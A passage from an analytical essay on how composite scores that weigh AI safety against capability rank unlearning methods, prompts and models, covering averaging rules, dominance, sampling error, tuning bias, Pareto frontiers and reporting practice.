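After the competition, the organisers varied the number of models they trained and how often they reused them. The leading methods mostly kept their order, which is useful to know because training the models takes a lot of compute. The exception was the version used in the competition itself, which needed the least compute and underrated one of the leading entries. But every version multiplied forgetting by accuracy in the same way, so the organisers didn't test other ways of weighing one against the other. The weighing matters because the entry with the best forgetting score, which removed 99% of the model's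 weights, also lost the most when the organisers took accuracy into account.

### What separates stable rankings from unstable ones

The share of pairs settled by dominance, where one method beats the other on every component, gives a first indication of how often a ranking can change. If the k components were unrelated, dominance would settle one in every 2^(k−1) pairs, which is half of them for two components, a quarter for three and an eighth for four. The table compares this with the actual share. Its last column shows the largest change in rank when the arithmetic mean replaces the harmonic mean or, for Cao and colleagues, when the median replaces the arithmetic mean.

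| Comparison | Components | Settled by dominance | Expected if unrelated | Lowest component score | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, prompts | 2 | 67% | 50% | .136 | 1 place |
| Thomas and colleagues, models | 2 | 50% | 50% | .596 | 1 place |
| Alam and colleagues | 4 | 22% | 13% | .050 | 2 places |
| Cao and colleagues | 9 | 32% | 0.4% | .109 | 1 place |
| Dorna and colleagues | 3 | 11% | 25% | .003 | 6 places |

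The nine metrics for financial queries are closely related, so a model that is better on one is usually better on most. Some weak models score well on the two efficiency metrics, and leaving those out would raise the share of pairs in which one model dominates the other from 32% to 72%. In the unlearning comparison, fewer pairs have a dominant technique than if the components were unrelated, because techniques that make a model forget more tend to do worse on privacy. I expect composites of safety and capability to look more like the unlearning case wherever the two trade off.

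One method can also come close to dominating another. In the image-generator comparison, RECE ranks first and UCE second. RECE trails UCE only on adherence to the prompt, by .004, and leads on the other three components by .012 to .038. In an arithmetic mean, adherence would need about 84% of the weight to reverse their order, with the rest divided equally among the other three components. This explains why first place was stable even though one method dominated the other in only 22% of all pairs.

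Rankings reverse more easily when composite scores are close, as with the pair at .589 and .585, but they can also reverse when the gap is large. Scissorhands has a harmonic mean of .575 compared with AdvUnlearn's .411, yet AdvUnlearn scores higher under the arithmetic mean. AdvUnlearn's harmonic mean is low because its robustness score is only .159, even though its other scores are all .78 or higher.

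Switching to a different mean changes the rank of a method with a near-zero score most when its other scores are high. The thought experiment has a competence score of .136, but it ranks ninth under all the ordinary means because its safety score isn't high enough to make up for that. EraseDiff has an image-quality score of .050 and ranks last under both the harmonic and arithmetic means. GradDiff's rank changes much more than either of theirs because its other two scores are high.

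### What a rank correlation leaves out

Two kinds of rank correlation are common in these checks. Spearman's ρ uses the change in each method's rank, d, among n methods:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse. It is unrelated to the τ in the robustness formula. Kendall's τ gives no extra weight to first place. When Cao and colleagues swapped the models in eighth and ninth place, it was .974, and it would have been the same if they had swapped first and second.

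A high correlation between two rankings is weaker evidence that the winner stayed the same when the leaderboard is larger. If the winner among 50 models fell to tenth place and the nine models behind it each moved up one, Spearman's ρ would still be .996. Listing which methods stay in the top three doesn't show whether the winner changed either. In two of the variants that Alam and colleagues tried, ρ was .973 and the top three stayed the same. Both would also be true if the winner had dropped to third, the next two methods had each moved up one place, and the rest had stayed where they were.

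A ranking can also change a lot while the top method stays the same. In the unlearning comparison, the rankings by arithmetic and harmonic mean have a Spearman correlation of only about .18, but SimNPO comes first in both. A developer choosing one technique would care more about SimNPO's first place than about the low correlation.

### Changing what goes into the score

Trying four means on the same components doesn't test whether those components were the right ones. In the comparison of prompts, half of the safety score is the share of harmless requests the model answers. If the safety score counted only refused jailbreaks, as many safety tests do, the harmonic mean recomputed from the published rates would move first-principles prompting from eighth place to fourth and "think step by step" from fifth to eighth. The same three strategies would stay on top, but the second and third would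 swap. The largest move would be four places, compared with one when the team changed the mean.

The image-generator ranking is also more sensitive to the choice of robustness test than to the formula. Alam and colleagues published three versions of the score, which differ only in the harmless data used for further training:

| Technique | General pictures | Prompts in other languages | Artistic and medical pictures |
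|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | .956 (1) | .886 (1) | .923 (1) |
| UCE | .940 (2) | .809 (3) | .915 (2) |
| ESD | .866 (3) | .607 (7) | .852 (5) |
| MACE | .842 (5) | .878 (2) | .898 (4) |
| STEREO | .689 (7) | .652 (6) | .908 (3) |

ESD falls from third to seventh with prompts in other languages. STEREO rises from seventh to third with artistic and medical pictures. RECE stays first in every version, so the choice of data matters less to someone who only wants the best method.

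Triantafillou and colleagues found a similar problem with another measure of forgetting, the gap between the treated and retrained models' accuracy on the deleted photos. Several methods had similar gaps but very different forgetting scores under the competition's measure. Replacing one measure with the other could therefore change the ranking much more than reusing some of the trained models did.

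### The SuperGLUE reversal

If an evaluator changes both a score's components and the type of mean at once, the effect of the new components can be mistaken for the effect of the new mean. Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, reranked several language benchmarks using geometric and harmonic means. On SuperGLUE, a set of English-language tasks, the model DeBERTa had overtaken the human baseline, but they found that both means put humans back in first place. They argued that the arithmetic mean had given a misleading ranking.

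Their table of results shows a different cause. The official arithmetic mean covers eight tasks, but the new means cover ten. The two extra tasks are diagnostic tests on which humans do better than DeBERTa, by 76.6 to 66.7 and 99.5 to 93.6. Recomputing all three means on both sets of tasks separates the two changes:

| Tasks | Mean | Humans | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Arithmetic | 89.8 | **90.3** |
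| Eight | Geometric | 89.1 | **89.9** |
| Eight | Harmonic | 88.3 | **89.5** |
| Ten | Arithmetic | **89.4** | 88.3 |
| Ten | Geometric | **88.7** | 87.6 |
| Ten | Harmonic | **88.0** | 86.9 |

DeBERTa beats humans under every mean on the original eight tasks, but adding two more tasks reverses the ranking under every mean. On the original eight, the geometric and harmonic means increase DeBERTa's lead because the lowest score on those tasks is the humans' 66.9 on a reading test.

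Shavrina and Malykh also report total points of 894.4 for humans and 882.6 for DeBERTa, alongside the official means of 89.8 and 90.3. Humans have the higher total but the lower mean, which would be impossible if the totals and means covered the same tasks.

They report an even larger change on GLUE, an earlier benchmark, where humans rise from sixteenth to first. Their table shows only eight columns of GLUE task scores, so we can't repeat the whole calculation, but on those columns DeBERTa leads humans by 89.7 to 85.1 under the geometric mean. The reversal must therefore depend on tasks that the table leaves out. On SuperGLUE, the argument for ranking humans first has to be about the two diagnostic tests, since changing the mean alone would leave DeBERTa ahead. None of this shows that those tests should be excluded.

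### Sampling error in close ranks

A ranking that stays the same under every formula can still depend on which questions were in the test. Thomas and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by resampling their test items 10,000 times and recomputing the whole score each time. The 95% interval is .697 to .884 for examples with reasoning and .647 to .840 for role prompting. The interval for the difference between them is −.063 to .153, so the data don't establish which is better. The top three methods ranked in the same order under all four averaging rules, but none of the differences among them was statistically significant.

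Some reversals are too small to show that the formula matters. Claude and DeepSeek swap places when the arithmetic mean replaces the harmonic mean, but their scores differ by only .002 under either formula. The resampling test couldn't distinguish the two models under the harmonic mean, so the swap is little help in choosing between them.

Close ranks on public leaderboards are uncertain for the same reason. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In this analysis, one entry counts as better than another only if the 95% interval for their difference excludes zero and the gap is at least two percentage points. Of the 45 pairs:

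- Five had a clear winner.
- One depended on whether each software project counted equally or in proportion to its number of tasks.
- The other 39 had too little evidence or too small a gap.

When Huang used wider intervals to allow for making 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner. Two of the top entries had success rates of 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two tasks. The two-point minimum is a choice, and a developer who loses nothing by switching models might accept a smaller gap, but would still need evidence that the gap isn't due to chance.

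SWE-bench measures only capability. Adding a safety test to the score also adds that test's sampling error. Suppose two models each refuse about 95% of harmful prompts, and an evaluator tests each model on a different set of 100. The 95% margin of error for the difference between their refusal rates is about six percentage points. If safety has half the weight, this error alone adds about three points of uncertainty to the difference between their composite scores. Using the same prompts for both models usually reduces the error, because some prompts are hard for both.

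On AgentRewardBench, another benchmark that Huang examined, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts graded the answers, while GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o-mini graded them. Testing more prompts would make the estimates from each grader more precise, but the evaluator would still have to decide which grader to use.

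## How to report results that trade safety against capability

Readers who disagree with an evaluator's weights should still be able to use the results. An evaluator can make that possible by following these steps:

1. Choose the formula, weights and reference points before testing any method.
2. Score some models whose right place in the ranking is known, and change the formula if it misplaces them.
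3. Give every method the same number of tuning trials, and tune on different data from the data used for ranking.
4. Publish every component score with its uncertainty.
5. Say which methods are dominated, and plot the rest.
6. State how much capability the score gives up for a point of safety.
7. Show how the ranking changes under other weights and averaging rules.

Fixing the scoring formula before seeing the results prevents evaluators from picking a winner and then finding a formula that favors it. In the unlearning comparison by Dorna and colleagues, five of the eight techniques can rank first in a plain weighted average, depending on the weights, so someone who set the weights after seeing the results could make any of those five win. The OECD handbook likewise recommends settling questions of method openly before building the indicator, to avoid manipulation.

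It's hard to know in advance whether a formula will behave sensibly, so the reference models come second. An evaluator who scores them before any competing method can still fix the formula without knowing which method the fix will help. If a fault turns up later, the evaluator should publish the rankings from both the old and new formulas.

### Checking the formula on reference models

Three reference models are especially useful for checking a scoring formula: the untreated model, a model that refuses everything and, for unlearning, a model retrained without the unwanted data. The formula fails if the model that refuses everything outscores a usable one, or if the untreated model outscores the retrained one. It also fails if methods meant to imitate the retrained model outscore it by more than measurement error.

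*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) includes an untreated model and a retrained model alongside ten unlearning techniques for models that take images and text. Its overall score is the arithmetic mean of forgetting, utility and robustness, where robustness covers resistance to attacks and to attempts to recover the deleted knowledge.

| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness | Overall |
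|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | .781 | .400 | .760 | .647 |
| MIP-Editor | .717 | .451 | .773 | .647 |
| UNDIAL | .722 | .454 | .745 | .640 |
| *Retrained model* | .696 | .444 | .776 | .638 |
| *Untreated model* | .687 | .421 | .759 | .622 |
| Gradient ascent | .774 | .066 | .881 | .574 |

The untreated model beats three of the ten techniques, including gradient ascent. That ranking may be reasonable, because a technique can do more harm than good. It is more worrying that gradient ascent's overall score is only .048 below the untreated model's, even though it left a model that scored zero on six of seven general ability tests. That model's failure to answer counts as both forgetting and resistance to attack, which makes up for most of the lost utility. A model that refuses everything would probably benefit in the same way.

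A deeper problem is that the forgetting score barely separates the untreated model from the retrained one. It averages five measurements, and the untreated model does better on four of them. Two of those four are distances from a retrained model, on which the retrained model ought to do best. Switching to a harmonic mean doesn't fix this, because MIP-Editor and UNDIAL still beat the retrained model. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, one of the two distances almost perfectly distinguished models that had learned the facts from models that hadn't, so the fault may lie in this experiment rather than in the metric. I would hold off on ranking the techniques until somebody finds the fault.

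### When the score chooses the model

Researchers usually train many versions of a method with different settings and enter the best one in the comparison. If they choose it by a composite score, the score's formula affects both which version of each method they compare and how the methods rank.

GradDiff's low privacy score in the comparison by Dorna and colleagues may be partly due to how they tuned it. They selected trials by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, and the GradDiff trial they chose scored .97 for forgetting and .79 for utility, for a mean of .87. Suppose another trial had stopped at .31 for forgetting, the retrained model's level, and kept a utility of .95. Its harmonic mean would have been .47, so the tuning rule would have rejected it, even though it might have had much better privacy.

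If credit for forgetting were capped at .31, the gentler trial would win. With both components divided by the retrained model's scores, it would score .98 and the selected trial would score .89. Dorna and colleagues warn that the choice of trial can change rankings considerably.

In ordinary machine learning, tuning on the test data exaggerates how well a model will do on new data. One argument for tuning on the data to be forgotten is that the developer knows exactly which data has to go. This seems right for forgetting, but it doesn't carry over to utility, because a utility test stands in for everything else people might ask the model to do.

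Chen and colleagues selected a version of each technique by the mean of forgetting and utility, using the same data they used for the ranking, and they acknowledge that the results "may be optimistic". Some techniques also had more opportunities to score well by chance, because MIP-Editor had 27 combinations of settings, GradDiff had nine, and gradient ascent and a pruning technique called MANU had three each.

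Suppose all the settings of a technique are equally good, and noise gives their tuning scores a standard deviation of .01. The best of 27 scores will then be about .020 too high on average, and the best of three about .008 too high, a difference of .012. Forgetting and utility make up two thirds of the overall score, so the extra trials would account for about .008 of MIP-Editor's .020 lead over MANU.

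The untreated model should be a candidate during tuning too. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it gets .554 on the tuning score, while the best versions of gradient ascent and two other techniques get .420, .430 and .543. By the evaluators' own criterion, leaving the model alone would have been better than using any of the three.

Keeping one component out of tuning provides a partial check. Dorna and colleagues held out privacy, and Chen and colleagues held out robustness. The check is only partial because a broken model can still do well on the held-out component, as happened with gradient ascent on robustness.

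### Publishing the components

Readers can apply their own weights to the component scores, but only if they know how precise the scores are and what was tested. On five of the seven general ability tests that Chen and colleagues used, every score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 questions per test. If all seven had 50 questions, sampling error in these tests alone would give the overall score a standard error of about .004, which is larger than UNDIAL's .002 lead over the retrained model.

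Evaluators should also publish the result for each prompt where they safely can, so that readers can compare models tested on the same prompts prompt by prompt. For trained methods, they should repeat the training with several random seeds and report the spread. They should name the exact model in the main table. Deniz and colleagues list "GPT-5" and "Claude-4.5" in theirs, but an appendix shows that they tested the smaller models GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

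### Plotting the Pareto frontier

The methods that no other method dominates form the Pareto frontier. On a plot of safety against capability, they lie along the upper right edge. Any method off the frontier is worse than some other method on one component and no better on the other, so a reader who cares only about these two components can ignore it.

Deniz and colleagues plotted several kinds of safety against willingness to answer harmless requests. Of their 20 highest-scoring models, six are on the frontier for jailbreak resistance and willingness to answer. The last column of the table shows the weight on jailbreak resistance that puts each model first in a weighted average of the two.

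| Model | Jailbreak resistance | Harmless requests answered | Weight for first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 79.6 | Above 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.5 | 82.3 | 40% to 73% |
| GPT-5 mini | 90.2 | 87.9 | 25% to 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.1 | 88.2 | None |
| Grok 4 Fast | 73.2 | 88.3 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 94.4 | Below 25% |

The frontier can correct a misleading description of a model. Deniz and colleagues describe OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a "safety-first" model that gives up usefulness for protection. But Claude Haiku 4.5 beats it on both services, by 98.5 to 91.9 and by 82.3 to 72.4, so gpt-oss-120b's refusals don't give it any jailbreak resistance that a more helpful model lacks.

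The two Grok models are on the frontier but never come first in a weighted average, because they lie below the straight line between GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They might not truly be on the frontier, since Grok 4.1 Fast leads GPT-5 mini by only 0.3 points on harmless requests, and a single model's score has a standard error of about 0.7 points with this number of prompts. A plot should therefore show error bars, and an evaluator shouldn't dismiss a method that is barely dominated.

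Dominance also becomes less useful as the number of components grows. On these two services, 14 of the 20 models are dominated (counting ties at the published precision). On all nine services, only Qwen3.5-4B is, because it does worse than the larger Qwen3.5-9B on every one. With many components, an evaluator can plot the two or three that matter most to the decision and list the rest in a table.

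### Stating the exchange rate

Few readers can tell from a formula how it weighs one metric against another, so the evaluator should show the trade-off using two real methods. Switching from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5 mini gains 5.6 points of willingness to answer and loses 8.3 points of jailbreak resistance. An equal-weight average counts a point of each the same, so it ranks Claude Haiku 4.5 higher. Someone who thinks a point of willingness to answer is worth two points of jailbreak resistance should prefer GPT-5 mini.

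Under a geometric or harmonic mean, the number of capability points that one safety point offsets varies by method, so the evaluator should report it for several methods. In the harmonic mean that Dorna and colleagues used, one point of forgetting offsets about ten points of utility for SimNPO but less than one for GradDiff.

### Sampling weights and rules

*Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed two checks for composite indicators. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the ranking varies with the evaluator's choices, and sensitivity analysis measures how much of that variation each choice causes. The OECD handbook recommends both and lists the choices to vary: which indicators to include, how to normalise them, how to fill in missing data, and which weights and averaging rule to use.

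The simplest version varies one weight at a time. For SimNPO, RMU and GradDiff in the unlearning comparison, we can vary the weight on forgetting and split the rest equally between privacy and utility. SimNPO stays first until the weight on forgetting reaches 39% under the arithmetic mean, 49% under the geometric mean and 35% under the harmonic mean. Equal weights put 33% on forgetting, so a slightly higher weight would move SimNPO out of first place under the harmonic mean.

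Varying one weight at a time misses most combinations. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which Risto Lahdelma, Joonas Hokkanen and Pekka Salminen introduced in 1998, draws thousands of sets of weights at random and counts how often each method gets each rank. It can draw the component scores at random too, within their margins of error. With only three methods and three components, we can calculate exactly how often each method comes first if every combination of weights is equally likely, as the table shows.

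| Mean | SimNPO | RMU | GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 61% | Under 0.1% | 38% |
| Geometric | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Harmonic | 57% | 43% | 0.4% |

SimNPO wins most often under every rule, but the second most frequent winner is either GradDiff or RMU, depending on the rule. If the rule is also chosen at random, SimNPO wins 62% of the time, RMU 20% and GradDiff 17%. In a sensitivity analysis, fixing the rule would remove, on average, only about 18% of the variation in whether GradDiff wins. The rest depends on the weights, alone or in combination with the rule.

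These percentages depend on which weights the evaluator considers possible, so they aren't probabilities that a technique is best. A uniform distribution over weights includes many that nobody would defend. If every component must have at least 20% of the weight, GradDiff wins only under the arithmetic mean, and only for 28% of the allowed weightings.

When all combinations of weights are equally likely, one component gets more than half the weight in 75% of draws with three components, but in only 3.5% of draws with nine. A ranking based on nine components can therefore look stable partly because few of the sampled weightings strongly favor one component.

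A few realistic sets of weights are more informative to a reader with a specific use in mind than thousands of random ones. Deniz and colleagues tried both. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights for their nine services. Eight models came first at least once, though one of the top four in the default ranking came first in 82% of draws. They also wrote six sets of weights for particular users, such as a hospital or a company that needs a coding assistant. Switching from one user's weights to another's reversed the order of 27% of pairs, on average, among the 15 highest-scoring models. GPT-4o ranked first for researchers and fourteenth for the coding assistant.

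### A sample report on three techniques

A report for readers choosing among SimNPO, RMU and GradDiff could begin with this table. The score is the equal-weight arithmetic mean with the fixed reference points suggested earlier, so forgetting beyond the retrained model's .31 does not raise it.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | .32 | .63 | 1.00 | .86 |
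| RMU | .47 | .50 | .61 | .69 |
| GradDiff | .97 | .003 | .79 | .60 |
| *Retrained model* | .31 | 1.00 | .99 | 1.00 |
| *Untreated model* | 0 | .10 | 1.00 | .33 |

The notes below the table would read:

- On the raw scores, none of the three techniques dominates another. If forgetting beyond .31 has no value, SimNPO dominates both of the others and ranks first whatever the weights.
- RMU ranks above GradDiff if privacy gets at least 29% of the weight that privacy and utility share.
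- One point of privacy offsets 1.1 points of utility. One point of forgetting offsets 2.9 points of privacy up to .31, and nothing after that.
- If extra forgetting does have value, SimNPO comes first for 57% to 69% of possible weights, depending on the averaging rule.
- Nobody has tested a model that refuses everything. With no utility at all, such a model could still score up to .67, so the score needs a minimum on utility.
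- The scores have no published margins of error, and the evaluators tuned the techniques without measuring privacy.

The reference points here come from the published results, so the example shows the format but isn't independent evidence for SimNPO. A real evaluation would have to set its reference points beforehand.

Readers can use the first note to choose a method for their purpose. A company deleting personal data on request wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, so it should choose SimNPO. A developer removing dangerous knowledge may not care whether an attacker can tell that the model once had it. That developer might accept GradDiff's loss of utility in exchange for more forgetting, after checking that the knowledge can't be recovered.

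### Whether to publish a single score

A single score is useful when someone has to choose one option, such as the winner of a competition, the best settings from an automated tuning run, or the supplier for a contract. If a public agency announces its formula with the call for bids, it can't adjust the weights later to favour a supplier. Bidders will tune their models to the formula, so the agency should keep the test prompts secret.

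A score fixed in advance also makes it harder for developers to advertise only their best results. In Deniz and colleagues' table of 20 models, eight come first or tie for first on one or more of the nine services, so five developers could truthfully claim to lead on at least one. Alam and colleagues published "a single leaderboard score" to make comparison easier, and the OECD handbook says that people find one number easier to interpret than a long list of indicators.

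But a composite can hide a serious failing, as the handbook also warns. Deniz and colleagues' overall score rose by 3.8 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, while the privacy score fell by 21.7. The handbook quotes a complaint that composites hide statisticians' work behind "a single number of dubious significance".

A combined score is often hard to interpret, even for people who accept its weights. Alam and colleagues say that only the relative ranking is meaningful in their score, not its size. Readers can't tell whether a lead of .02 is large enough to matter without going back to the components.

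I think the case for a single score is strong when one person or organisation will act on it, can defend its exchange rate between safety and capability, and has checked it against reference models. The case is weak for a public leaderboard whose readers have different uses for the models, since any one set of weights will be wrong for most of them. It is weakest when some failure would rule a model out, because a minimum threshold handles that better than any weight.

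As a compromise, Deniz and colleagues keep a default ranking but let users set their own weights. This helps readers who know what they need, but many will probably look only at the default, so the evaluators still need to justify its weights. A reasonable test is whether they would use the default score to choose a model for themselves. If they wouldn't, they should publish the components and the frontier without it.
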